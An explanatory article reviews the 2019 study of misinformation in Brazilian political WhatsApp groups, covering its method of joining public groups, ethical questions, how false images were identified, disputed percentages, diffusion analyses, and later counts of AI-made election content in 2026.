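# The 2019 study of misinformation in Brazilian WhatsApp groups by Resende, Melo, Benevenuto and co-authors

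## What did the study examine, and how did it collect messages from an encrypted app?

*(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (Resende, Melo et al., 2019), presented in May 2019, was one of the first large studies of political misinformation on WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging app. It examines what members of several hundred Brazilian political groups posted during a national truck drivers' strike in May 2018 and during the first round of that year's election campaign, which brought Jair Bolsonaro to the presidency. Five of the seven researchers worked at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Brazil, and the other two worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany and at IBM Research.

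The researchers wanted to know what people share in the WhatsApp groups they studied, whether that includes misinformation, and how political material, especially false material, moves between WhatsApp and the rest of the web. WhatsApp has no public posts that researchers can download, as they could from Twitter, and it doesn't show how often a picture has been shared, so much of the paper's interest lies in how the team got any data at all.

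### WhatsApp in 2018

About 120 million Brazilians used WhatsApp for family chat, business and news. Most mobile plans did not count WhatsApp traffic against the customer's data allowance. Benevenuto and Melo (2024) argue in *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* that many poorer users came to equate the app with the internet, and that someone who received a false story there might have had trouble checking it elsewhere.

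WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation can read it, and the company cannot. In 2018 a group could have up to 256 members. Groups were private by default, and an administrator decided who joined, but each group could have an invitation link. If someone posted that link on a website or social network, anyone who found it could join, which made the group public. Public groups were not unusual in Brazil, where 76% of WhatsApp users belonged to groups and 58% belonged to groups with people they did not know, according to a survey cited in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019).

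The app also made it easy to pass messages on. A user could send a new message to 256 contacts or groups at once, and could forward a received one to 20 chats, or five in India, a limit WhatsApp later applied everywhere. Forwarding a picture to 20 full groups sent it to about 5,100 people. The forwarded copy did not show who had made it.

### Joining as a member

WhatsApp encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but every member of a group can read the group's messages. The UFMG team could therefore collect messages by joining groups and saving what they received, without breaking the encryption.

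Garimella and Tyson (2018), in *WhatsApp, Doc?*, had already shown that this method works on a large scale. They compiled 2,500 invitation links from web searches, drew 200 at random, and used a script that operates a web browser to join the groups. They needed only one phone number. Over six months of 2017, they gathered 454,000 messages from 178 groups. More than half of the users had Indian numbers, and the subjects ranged from English lessons to sex. Garimella and Tyson concluded that researchers would have to choose their starting groups carefully to get meaningful results.

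Resende and colleagues looked for political WhatsApp groups by searching for invitations, which normally contain the string "chat.whatsapp.com". They entered that string into the search engines of Google, Twitter and Facebook, each time with a word from a dictionary about the 2018 elections. The dictionary contained names of politicians and parties, and words associated with political extremism. In his master's thesis on the campaign data, *Analyzing Information Dissemination in Publicly Accessible Politically Oriented WhatsApp Groups*, Resende (2019) adds that the great majority of the links came from websites that list WhatsApp groups, and the others from posts by candidates and political communities. The team read the group names, discarded groups unrelated to politics, and reported 3,444 distinct links, of which 1,828 still worked.

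The filter was not strict. The team's published diagram of connected groups for the strike includes "Sport News", "English Language" and "Musicas para todos" (music for everyone), though groups do change their names.

A phone has to join each group and store everything its members send, so the phones' memory limited how many groups the team could monitor. The team had three phones, two running Android and one running iOS. During the campaign they monitored 364 groups, about a fifth of the number of working links. They give no rule for how they chose these groups.

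The team used Garimella and Tyson's tool to join the groups. They fetched the messages with WebWhatsAppAPI, a program that automatically operates the browser version of WhatsApp, and copied the results to a server at intervals. For each message they kept the group's name and identifier, the time, the text or media file, and a code that replaced the sender's phone number and user name, which they then discarded. The study counts each phone number as one user, so someone with two numbers counts twice.

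Twitter counts how many times a tweet is shared, but on a messaging app each copy arrives as a separate file with no link to the others. To identify copies of the same image, Resende and colleagues used a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint calculated from how the image looks. It stays the same, or nearly so, when somebody resizes the image or alters it slightly. An ordinary checksum would miss such copies because it is calculated from the file's bytes, which change when an image is resized or recompressed. The researchers treated all images with the same fingerprint as copies of one image, which let them count its shares, list the groups it had reached and put its appearances in order of time. Because the fingerprints had to be identical, a more heavily edited copy could be counted as a new image, so the share counts are, if anything, too low.

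### The strike and the campaign

The strike began among self-employed truck drivers angry at frequent and unpredictable rises in the price of diesel, which the state-owned company Petrobras sets. Their blockades, in 24 states and the Federal District, led to shortages of food, medicine and petrol. The UFMG team gave a sample of the messages to BBC reporters, who concluded that the drivers had organised through WhatsApp groups without central coordination, often by sending voice messages that urged colleagues to join or to hold out. The second dataset runs from the official start of the election campaign to the day of the first round.

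| | Truck drivers' strike | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Period (2018) | 21 May to 2 June | 16 August to 7 October |
| Groups | 141 | 364 |
| Users | 5,272 | 18,725 |
| Messages | 121,781 | 789,914 |
| Text messages | 95,424 (78% of messages) | 591,162 (75% of messages) |
| Images | 11,610 (10%) | 110,954 (14%) |
| Videos | 9,752 (8%) | 73,310 (9%) |
| Audio messages | 4,995 (4%) | 14,488 (2%) |
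| Web links inside texts | 11,728 | 92,654 |

Text is the most common type of message in both columns. Images are the most common media files, making up 14% of all messages in the campaign, and the team studied misinformation only in images. The team monitored the campaign for 53 days and the strike for only 13, so the columns are not directly comparable. The average user shared ten images in the campaign and five in the strike. Resende and colleagues take this as a sign of more intense sharing during the campaign, but grant that longer monitoring may explain part of such differences. It may explain all of this one, because the average user shared fewer images per day in the campaign.

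To learn what the popular images were about, the team asked three volunteers to label 220 images from the strike, drawn from the 20 most shared each day, and the 100 most shared images from the campaign. An image could have several labels, and a label counted if two volunteers chose it. Half of the strike images and 80% of the campaign images were political. Satire (jokes about the strike) and activism (messages of support) were common among the strike images. About a fifth of the campaign images expressed an opinion, typically a public figure's. Agreement among the volunteers was only moderate, with an average Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.6 for the strike and 0.42 for the campaign. That is enough to support the broad findings, but not small differences between categories. The volunteers labeled only the type of content, and fact-checkers assessed whether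 it was true.

### Whom the groups stand for

Resende and colleagues say they know of no way to assess how representative their groups were, since even the total number of public groups in Brazil is not publicly known. The sample is skewed in a known direction, though, because the method finds only groups whose links someone has advertised and that match a list of political words. It therefore excludes family chats and closed party groups.

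In October 2018, Fabrício Benevenuto, a UFMG professor and co-author who helped create the monitoring system, explained why he thought public groups were worth studying in BuzzFeed News' *As Facebook Shows Off Its "Election War Room," A Massive WhatsApp Scandal*. He conceded that nobody knew how well public groups represent private ones. But he thought it reasonable to assume that people running a misinformation campaign would want the largest possible audience and would therefore post in existing public groups, which he called "the front door for misinformation to reach the private groups".

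This is plausible, but it is an assumption about what campaigners do, and the data cannot confirm it because they cover only public groups. Resende and colleagues cite an April 2018 BBC report that attributed 51% of the spread of fake news on WhatsApp to family groups. That figure is consistent with families getting their stories from public groups, but it is equally consistent with stories spreading through private groups that had little need of public ones. In 2024, Benevenuto and Melo still wrote only that it is "reasonable to speculate" that content moves from producers to local activists, then to public groups and on to private chats.

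### The question of consent

The members of these groups never agreed to take part in research. Resende and colleagues do not mention notifying the groups or having an ethics committee review the study. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, describes the change such methods brought as a move from "working with users", through interviews and access to their own accounts, to "working as users".

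Garimella and Tyson had defended this kind of collection by arguing that members of a public group know strangers will read their messages, and that under WhatsApp's privacy policy, users share their messages and profile, including their phone number, with everyone else in the group. Any member could already save and email up to 10,000 messages, and the tool only automates this. They advised researchers not to keep phone numbers, to delete the database on the phone after extraction, and to turn off automatic downloads in case somebody posts illegal material. They released only data about the messages, without the content.

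The defence is weaker than it seems, because people can know that strangers read their messages without agreeing to let a university store and analyse them. Benevenuto and Melo also explain that a group becomes public when the manager or any other user posts its link openly, so not every member can be sure that the group is public.

Comprova, a project in which 24 Brazilian newsrooms checked election rumours together, published a WhatsApp number and asked people to send in suspicious messages. It received 105,078 messages in 12 weeks. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos contrasts this with the UFMG method and writes that Comprova relied on submissions "because of issues around consent". He also calls the tipline the only possible way to collect such data without violating WhatsApp's terms of service. But Comprova saw only the messages that people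 doubted and took the trouble to report. Burgos noticed few classic memes, possibly because people don't think to check jokes. The consent was also partial, because someone who sends in a forwarded message can't consent for whoever wrote it. Comprova's journalists also used data from public groups through WhatsApp Monitor, the website on which the UFMG team displayed each day's most-shared content.

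A later approach, described in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024), asks participants for their data and lets them oversee its collection. The researchers aimed to study private chats without directly observing the messages. This approach is much closer to ordinary research ethics and reaches chats that can't be found by searching for links, but it is difficult to scale. Garimella and Tyson mention an earlier project that took data directly from the phones of 92 volunteers. Because the messages were private, its researchers studied features such as text length rather than content.

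The safeguards Resende and colleagues adopted protect members' identities but do not address consent. They replaced phone numbers and user names with codes, discarded the originals, periodically deleted the messages from the three phones, and showed no personal identifiers to the journalists who used WhatsApp Monitor. However, they kept the names of the groups and printed many of them in their diagrams. If a group's invitation link still works, a reader can use the name to find the group and see its members' numbers. *WhatsApp and transparency* (2023), an article on political communication research in Brazil, attributes part of the ethical difficulty to the closed design of the platforms, and its proposals include measures to make them more transparent and easier to study.

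### Where the method went next

Other teams took up the approach quickly. According to *Networks in a World Unknown*, there were 12 English-language studies of public WhatsApp groups by late March 2020, six of them by one research group.

Melo and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, used the same link-based joining and perceptual hashing to study elections in three countries and test whether limits on forwarding slow the spread of messages. Their data include 784,000 distinct images and cover 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. In *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) had journalists help label images from thousands of public groups in India before the 2019 national election.

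Javed, Shuja and colleagues (2020) used the method in Pakistan for *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan*. They searched for invitation links together with the names and slogans of political parties, and had begun monitoring 227 groups in January 2020 when the pandemic, which they had not planned to study, arrived. They made two changes to the method. Their WhatsApp profile, which group members could view, stated that the account was collecting information for research. They also accepted near matches between image fingerprints, which catches more altered copies but risks grouping different pictures together.

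Collecting data was easier on Telegram, a rival app with looser rules. For *Telegram Monitor*, Júnior, Melo and colleagues (2022) joined 232 Brazilian political groups and channels before the 2022 election. Telegram provides an official interface for collecting data, so they could state that they had not violated its terms of service. New members can also usually read a group's whole history, whereas WhatsApp collection starts only on the day the phone joins. About two thirds of the groups and channels had more than 256 members, the maximum on WhatsApp.

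Researchers kept using the method on WhatsApp. *A Sticker is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) uses more than six million messages from 1,063 Brazilian political groups during the 2022 campaign. It describes joining public groups as an "effective and popular practice" and cites the 2019 paper. The UFMG team continued its own monitoring until 2023, and researchers have since used the archive in medicine. Santos, Reis and colleagues (2025) studied talk about vaccines in public groups in *Caracterização da (Des)Informação das Narrativas sobre Vacinação em Grupos Públicos no WhatsApp*. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) took messages from 2020 to 2023 from the repository introduced in the 2019 paper and selected about 80,000 that mention vaccination, from 932 groups. Four medical professionals labelled 950 of them for testing software that detects health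 misinformation. This time a research ethics committee approved the study, but the team still did not ask the groups' members for consent. The team also still could not tell how well the groups represent the population, because WhatsApp offers researchers no official access.

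## How much of what circulated was false?

The campaign data contain almost 70,000 different images, too many to investigate one by one, so Resende and colleagues relied on fact-checking agencies. These are news organisations that investigate claims and publish verdicts on them. The researchers asked one agency to examine a short list of popular images and wrote a program to search for published verdicts on all the images. Together, the two methods identified 85 misinformation images.

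### Asking Agência Lupa

The team gave 61 of the most-shared election images to Agência Lupa, a leading Brazilian fact-checking agency. Lupa set aside 14 that made no factual claim. Of the other 47, it classed 17 (36.2%) as misinformation, 5 (10.6%) as true, and 25 (53.2%) as misleading or inconclusive, meaning that public information did not support them.

Other agencies had already checked 22 of the 47 images, including all 17 misinformation images and all 5 true ones. None had checked the other 25, which are the misleading or inconclusive images. Some of these may have been falsehoods that nobody had yet investigated, and others may have been claims that no public record could settle. The 17 misinformation images and these 25 together make up about nine in ten of the factual images, but the results don't show that all of them were false.

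### Searching for published verdicts

The program submitted every image to Google Images, which returns web pages with matching pictures. If a page belonged to one of six Brazilian fact-checking sites, the program applied that page's verdict to the image. It found 70 false images in the election data and only 2 in the strike data, so the team studied misinformation only in the election campaign. The strike count may be low because few false images circulated, or because fact-checking agencies published few checks of them.

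A program like this can also mislabel a true image. If a fact-checking page shows the original photograph beside the doctored one, a search for the original may lead to a page marked "false". Resende and colleagues do not mention checking the labels by hand. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, used the same search and then checked each match by hand.

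The two methods found only two images in common, and both were fabricated. One shows Dilma Rousseff, Brazil's president until her impeachment in 2016, beside Fidel Castro. The picture of Castro dates from when Rousseff was 11. This was the most popular image in the campaign data. In *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, Benevenuto and Melo describe it as an attempt to associate her with communism and stir up fear of a communist dictatorship. The other image places former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was in prison during the campaign, next to the man who had stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally, in order to link Lula to the attack.

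### What the small overlap implies

The 85 misinformation images are Lupa's 17 plus the program's 70, minus 2 duplicates. The program therefore missed 15 of Lupa's images, which should have been easy to find because they were among the most shared of the campaign and other agencies had already checked all of them. This suggests that Resende and colleagues were wrong to expect that they had caught most of the false images in their data, especially those with the greatest impact.

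A rough calculation, which Resende and colleagues do not make, suggests how many more false images the program may have missed. It found 2 of the 17 images, or 12%. If it found the same proportion of all the false images that agencies had checked, the 70 it found came from a total of about 595. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from two rounds of trapping. With only 17 test cases, the success rate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 36%, which puts the total between roughly 190 and 4,800. Even the low end is more than twice 85, and these totals exclude false images that no agency checked.

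Reis and colleagues suggest that the program probably missed false images because many agencies do not publish the image that circulated. To avoid helping a false story spread, they often post only an altered version of the image and leave out other versions of the story. An image search then has nothing to match, so the number of false images the program finds depends partly on how agencies illustrate their articles.

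The UFMG researchers and their colleagues later tried to find more of the false images. For *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020), they downloaded more than 100,000 images from Brazilian fact-checking sites and compared them with the WhatsApp images, using a perceptual hash that tolerates cropping and small additions of text. They also repeated the Google search. In data up to November 2018, after the second round of the election, they found 135 false images, which 919 users had posted 2,209 times in 184 groups. They still could not say what proportion of all the false images they had found.

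### The 85 images in proportion

How large the problem looks depends on what one divides by.

| | Misinformation images | Total in the campaign data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct images | 85 | 69,675 | 0.12% |
| Times members posted an image | 1,168 | 110,959 | 1.05% |
| Groups | 157 | 364 | 43% |
| Users, out of those who posted any image | 624 | about 10,900 | 5.7% |
| Users, out of everyone in the data | 624 | 18,725 | 3.3% |

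Resende and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a share of "all users", but it is a share of the users who posted images. The share of groups that received a misinformation image is high, at 43%, because one such image is enough for a group to count. These images could still have made up a tiny part of what the groups' members saw.

On average, users posted each misinformation image about 14 times and each unchecked image fewer than twice. Both methods of finding misinformation images favoured popular ones, so this difference does not show that people prefer false images. Lupa's list consisted of widely shared images, and fact-checking agencies are more likely to investigate a picture that has already spread widely.

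If the labels are right, the 1% figure is best read as the minimum share of images in these groups that were false. It would be an estimate of the actual share only if every unchecked image were true, which Resende and colleagues say they can't guarantee. The figure also excludes text, video and audio.

The 36% figure covers only 47 images from the top of the popularity ranking, which remained after Lupa removed 14 opinion images. Including those 14 lowers the share to 28%. Neither percentage can be applied to the tens of thousands of images further down the ranking, most of which members posted only a few times.

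A proper estimate would require fact-checkers to examine a random sample of images. The researchers came closer to this in India, where three journalists labelled 500 randomly chosen images and 2,000 of the most shared. They identified 605 distinct misinformation images, about 24% of the 2,500. This is not an estimate for all images either, because popular images dominate the combined sample, but the researchers included the random images to show how common misinformation was beyond the most popular ones. Nobody labelled the Brazilian data in the same way.

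### How 8 false images became "nearly 92%"

Lupa made a separate count in October 2018, and its results have been more widely reported than the paper's. It used the UFMG monitoring system to examine the 50 images that appeared most often in 347 public groups between 16 August and the first round of voting. According to Poynter (2018), 8 of the 50 were completely false, 16 were real but taken out of context, and 4 were completely true. The other 22 fell somewhere in between.

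Later accounts summarise these 50 images with quite different percentages:

- **16%** were completely false (8 images).
- **48%** were either false or out of context (24 images).
- **56%** were misleading, according to the New York Times op-ed that published the count. That is 28 images, so it includes four of those in between.
- **88%** were "fake or misleading", according to the 2020 dataset paper. That would be 44 images, a number that no combination of Poynter's categories produces.
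- **"Nearly 92%"** were fake or misleading, according to Benevenuto and Melo in 2024. That matches 46 images, which is every image except the 4 true ones.

Descriptions of the period also differ. Poynter gives it as the whole first-round campaign, which lasted more than seven weeks. In the dataset paper, it is the last month before the elections, and Benevenuto and Melo give three weeks.

The 92% figure is defensible only as a measure of how few of the images were completely true, because it includes every image in the middle group as fake or misleading. Lupa had not judged those images completely false or out of context. The most informative summary is the original one, that about half of the most popular images had a clear fault and a sixth were completely false. Like the 36% figure, it applies only to the most popular images.

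### Other ways of sampling WhatsApp

Daniel Avelar, a journalist and master's student at Swansea University, analysed 11,957 viral messages from 296 political groups during the same campaign. He reported in Poynter (2019) that almost 39% contained claims that fact-checkers had found false, 3% contained factual information, and fact-checkers had not examined the remaining 58%. At least 78% of the groups received false information, almost twice the proportion in the UFMG data.

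The 39% and 1% figures can both be correct because Avelar looked only at viral messages, whereas the 1% is a share of all image posts, including pictures that a single user posted once. Of the messages in Avelar's sample that had a fact-checking verdict, about 93% were false, presumably because agencies choose claims they already doubt. He warned that his findings could not be generalised to all Brazilian WhatsApp users.

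Tiplines like Comprova's provide a different sample. In *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024) studied 49,422 submissions from 14,959 users to three fact-checking organisations. They also had 223,621 queries to a chatbot run by the electoral court, the TSE. The largest group of matching submissions that made a claim consisted of 210 copies of a video falsely alleging that a vote would not count if the voter pressed the confirmation button too quickly.

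As with Comprova, these numbers don't measure what share of WhatsApp messages was false, because they cover only what people chose to submit. Submissions were also concentrated, with 5% of tipline users sending 41% of the distinct items. But submissions can come from private chats, which researchers in public groups never see.

Even so, each tipline probably captures only a small part of what circulates. Only 18% of the videos and 1% of the images appeared in both the fact-checkers' tiplines and the court's chatbot. Hale and colleagues also found that the amount of new text content rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. If the tiplines had captured nearly everything, additional users would mostly have sent messages that others had already submitted.

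Private chats that users donate for research would come closest to what ordinary people receive. Researchers could recruit donors who resemble the population, draw messages at random and have all of them checked, rather than rely on those an agency or a worried reader picks out. The sample would still have gaps because people can refuse, and those with embarrassing chats have more reason to. Chauchard and Garimella (2022) took a related approach by asking group administrators for consent. Hale and colleagues cite this as an alternative to joining public groups, though administrators who agree may not run typical groups.

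### Counts from the 2026 election

Lupa's VigIA project, run with an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas to count election material made with AI, logged 1,941 suspicious items between 16 August and 28 September 2026. Researchers ran images and videos through three detection tools, then reviewed the results themselves. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, reports that they had analysed 972 items and confirmed AI use in 920. Of these, 554 were deepfakes, which make a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. By 24 October, the day before the runoff, the total had reached 1,423 AI-made posts, 54% of them not labelled as AI-made, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

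The 920 items are 95% of those analysed, but this share doesn't measure how much election content was made with AI, because the project collected only items that already looked suspicious. AI-made content also isn't necessarily false. The most common purpose was promoting a candidate, at 45%, and about a quarter of the items were humour or satire.

Even the number of AI-made posts depends heavily on how one looks for them. VigIA's 920 confirmed items amount to about 21 a day. Shortly before the campaign officially began, Caniato (2026) reported in *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia* that the Brazilian group Democracia em Xeque had found more than 400 a day from politicians and their supporters.

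Little of this concerns WhatsApp. VigIA collects from messaging apps and social networks, but 202 of its first 314 suspicious items came from Facebook and 62 from Instagram, according to Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026). That leaves at most 50 from all other networks and apps, including WhatsApp. The number may be small because WhatsApp is hard to search, rather than because little AI-made material circulates there.

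The electoral court examined one pro-Lula WhatsApp channel in October 2026, after a complaint from the campaign of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The court did not find the reported falsehoods, but *TSE registra mensagens apagadas no canal de Janones* (Godoy, 2026) reports that it recorded deleted messages and limitations in its analysis. An inspection that begins after a complaint can miss messages already deleted.

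## Did false images spread faster, and did they start on WhatsApp?

Resende and colleagues concluded that misinformation images spread faster than other images and that many appeared on WhatsApp before appearing on the Web. Both conclusions rest on clear differences in the data. But the misinformation images were unusually popular, and the team found most of them through fact-checkers' web pages. These two facts could explain much of what the team observed.

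### Links between groups

To see how an image could travel between groups, the team built a network that linked two groups if at least one person had posted images in both. A second network linked any two users who had posted images in the same group.

| | Groups, strike | Groups, campaign | Users, campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups or users | 136 | 333 | 10,860 |
| Links | 55 | 842 | 492,217 |
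| Average links for each | 0.8 | 5.1 | 90.9 |
| Largest connected component | 25 (18%) | 206 (62%) | 8,934 (82%) |
| Average path, in steps | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.95 |

During the campaign, 62% of the groups belonged to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of links joined each of them to every other. Two connected groups were an average of 3.46 steps apart. The strike network was far sparser, with less than one link per group. Part of that difference probably comes from the shorter monitoring period, which gave people less time to post images in a second group.

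Resende and colleagues compare this structure to that of Twitter or Facebook and conclude that it could make a message go viral. The links show only possible routes, though. The user network is also dense partly because the team linked every pair of people who posted images in the same group, so a group with 100 such people automatically produces 4,950 links. Resende points out in his thesis that the networks also lack some links, because they count only people who post images. Someone who silently reads one group and posts in another can also carry a picture between them.

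### Which groups posted first

The team then drew a network of the misinformation images alone. An arrow runs from group A to group B if such an image appeared first in A and later in B. The network includes only groups that received at least two of the images. A few groups have many outgoing arrows, and Resende and colleagues call them the main "seeds". Other groups received many false images but were rarely the first to receive them. The researchers suggest that a small number of groups spread a large fraction of the false images.

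Appearing first in the sample does not prove this. Suppose an image appears in group A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. The network shows arrows from A to B and from A to C, but the person who posted it in C may have found it in B, in a family chat or on Facebook. Group A may also have received it from one of the many groups the team did not monitor. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that reconstructing such paths requires many assumptions, and that the potential for error grows with the number of people involved. That warning concerns platforms such as Twitter, which, unlike the WhatsApp data, record who originally posted an item.

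Busy groups will also be the first to post false images more often by chance. A group that produces a tenth of all image posts should be first with roughly a tenth of the false images, even if its members play no special part in spreading them. In the Brazilian data, the group that was first most often also had the most users and the most images overall. To identify the groups that really seed false images, researchers would need to compare each group's share of first appearances with its share of all posts. Resende and colleagues do not report that comparison.

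### How long the images lasted and how quickly they returned

The team measured speed by lifetime and burst time. An image's lifetime is the time between its first and last recorded share, and a burst time is the time between two consecutive shares of the same image, in any monitored group. For both, the team used messages from a longer period, 23 April to 22 October 2018, to follow images beyond the official campaign.

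The study compared misinformation images with unchecked ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test uses a curve for each set of images, showing the percentage of times that fall below each value, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

The lifetimes of misinformation images and unchecked images did not differ detectably (p = 0.78). About 70% of images in both sets lasted up to 100 hours. Burst times, the intervals between shares of the same image, did differ (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁰). Members reposted a misinformation image within 100 minutes in 60% of cases, compared with 40% for unchecked images.

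The p-value for lifetimes is less informative than the one for burst times because the lifetime test included only 85 misinformation images. By a rough calculation, the lifetime curves would have had to differ by about 15 percentage points to reach the usual threshold of significance, so a smaller difference could have gone undetected. The burst-time test used more than 1,000 gaps between shares, so a difference of about 4 points would have been enough.

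However, the test assumes that measurements are independent, and gaps between shares of the same image are not independent. The fabricated picture of Rousseff with Castro was shared 125 times, so it alone contributed 124 gaps, more than a tenth of the total for misinformation images. The evidence that the curves differ is therefore weaker than the tiny p-value suggests.

### Popularity or falsehood?

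Misinformation images averaged 13.7 shares and unchecked images 1.6, partly because both ways of finding false images were more likely to pick up popular ones. An image that appears only once has no burst time, so the comparison of burst times leaves out most unchecked images. According to Resende's thesis, only 22% of them appeared at least twice. His figures imply that members posted those images about four times each on average, which is still far below 13.7.

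The selection was also stricter than the paper suggests. The paper says the program searched for all the images, but the thesis says it searched only for the 13,688 that members had shared more than once.

Popularity alone can shorten burst times. Suppose two true images each circulate for 100 hours, and members post one 4 times and the other 14 times. The first has 3 gaps between posts, averaging 33 hours, and the second has 13, averaging less than 8 hours, so the second seems to spread four times as fast. In the Brazilian data, the false images had similar lifetimes to the unchecked ones but many more shares, so their burst times had to be shorter on average.

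To separate the effect of falsehood from that of popularity, researchers could match each false image with true images that had the same number of shares. They would also have to match them by week, because members posted far more images just before the vote. They could then compare how long each image took to reach, say, its tenth share, counting each image once. This would require many more verified true images than the five Lupa confirmed.

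Researchers have compared true and false content of equal reach on Twitter, but apparently nobody has done so on WhatsApp. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander matched cascades, the chains of shares that begin with a single post, by size. They concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily people pass them on. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that we should expect this similarity if people share news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and not mainly because they think it is true.

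Evidence on speed is mixed. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chile's protests and the pandemic, found that false content on Twitter took 2 hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took 6 hours. Because both times are for the same number of users, final popularity cannot explain the difference as it can for burst times. But *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) found longer average gaps between posts in fake cascades than in true ones, the reverse of the Brazilian image result.

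Matching images by popularity also has a limitation: if being false makes an image more popular, matching removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Researchers can't use the Brazilian data to estimate the size of that effect, because the team selected popular images when it looked for false ones.

Two further measures in Resende's thesis give a less dramatic picture. The first is the time from an image's first appearance in any group to its first appearance in another. For misinformation images, 60% of these times were under 50 hours, compared with 70 hours for unchecked images. Popularity distorts this measure less because it counts from the first share, not the previous one. It is probably the best evidence in the data that false images reached new groups sooner, though the difference is modest. The second measure is the time between an image's first share in a group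 and later shares in the same group. False images were slower on this measure, with 60% of the times under 100 hours, compared with 50 hours for unchecked images.

### WhatsApp or the Web first?

To find out where images came from, the team searched for each one with Google Images and used the date Google had indexed it to estimate when it first appeared on the Web. They then compared this date with the image's first appearance in a monitored group.

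| First appearance | Misinformation images | Unchecked images |
|---|---|---|
| On WhatsApp | 35% | 3% |
| On both, the same day | 20% | 2% |
| On the Web | 45% | 95% |

The paper's results section and the thesis both put the share of misinformation images that came from WhatsApp at 35%, which would be about 30 of the 85 images. The paper's introduction gives 30%, without explaining the difference.

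The figures contain another inconsistency. The paper reports that 80% of all campaign images appeared first on the Web, 14% appeared on both the same day and 6% appeared first on WhatsApp. Almost all of these images are unchecked, so the percentages should nearly match those in the last column of the table, but the paper does not explain why they differ. Even if the share appearing first on WhatsApp were 6% instead of 3%, the contrast with the misinformation images would remain large.

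Google's date is only a rough guide to when an image appeared online. Google may index a page days after someone publishes it, and it can't index closed Facebook groups or deleted posts. Both problems make images seem to have appeared on WhatsApp first more often than they did. The small sample of groups has the opposite effect, because an image may have circulated elsewhere on WhatsApp long before it reached a monitored group.

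Old photographs can also obscure where a false claim started. Images that appeared first on the Web took an average of 425 days to reach the monitored groups if they were misinformation, and 511 days if they were unchecked. For images that appeared first on WhatsApp, the average delays before they reached the Web were less than 6 days and 9 days. Delays of more than a year suggest that many of the pictures were old ones being reused. If someone on WhatsApp attached a false claim to an old news photograph, the search could find the original, and the study would then count the image as coming from the Web even though the false claim began on WhatsApp.

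The team's labelling method creates a more serious bias. The program identified each false image through a fact-checking page, which is itself an appearance of the image on the Web. That appearance is usually late, because agencies tend to check a picture after it has spread. The paper does not say whether the team left out such pages when it dated the images, but Resende's thesis says the analysis included fact-checkers' sites and excluded no domain.

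If an image was created on WhatsApp and never appeared elsewhere, it has no Web date and drops out of the comparison. But if an agency debunks the image three days later, the agency's article gives it a Web date, and it counts as having appeared first on WhatsApp. This raises the WhatsApp share for misinformation images and lowers it for unchecked ones, even if equal proportions of both began on WhatsApp.

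It is not known how much of the difference this explains. A fact-checking page affects the result only if it was the earliest page that Google found, and 86% of the misinformation images also appeared on Twitter and 55% on Facebook, compared with 36% and 20% of unchecked images. But some of the tweets were also refutations. The Twitter accounts that posted the most misinformation images included those of Agência Lupa, the newspaper Folha and the presidential candidate Fernando Haddad, who posted the images to deny them. The team could test the finding by removing fact-checks and refutations and recalculating the percentages.

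Popularity also affects the comparison, because the monitored groups have more chances to catch an image early if members post it 14 times than if they post it once. Many false images were new inventions about the campaign, whereas the unchecked images included whatever else members found online. A fairer comparison would use true political images that were equally new and popular.

Resende and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the order of appearance. They write that "we cannot claim they map exactly the actual information flow", and they conclude only that WhatsApp "may have been a relevant source". They are less careful in the introduction, where they call WhatsApp the "primary source" of 30% of the misinformation images.

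In Pakistan, Javed and colleagues compared WhatsApp images with those in 800,000 tweets about COVID-19. They found about 1,500 images on both platforms, and these appeared on WhatsApp an average of four days earlier. Their method avoids the labelling problem, because annotators judged the WhatsApp images directly and the dates came from the tweets. However, the team collected only tweets with certain hashtags, so it could have missed earlier tweets of the same images. The four-day average also covers all kinds of images, so it doesn't show that false ones were especially likely to start on WhatsApp.

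### Text and audio

*Analyzing Textual (Mis)Information Shared in WhatsApp Groups* (Resende, Melo and colleagues, 2019), by five of the seven researchers and a new colleague, Julio Reis, covers written messages. In his thesis, Resende analyzed text from the same campaign. He kept the 59,979 messages with at least 180 characters, to exclude greetings and small talk, and grouped near-copies into 37,674 distinct texts. He then compared their wording with summaries of 1,234 claims that fact-checkers had found false in 2018, and checked the closest matches by hand. He found 69 false texts, which members had shared 578 times.

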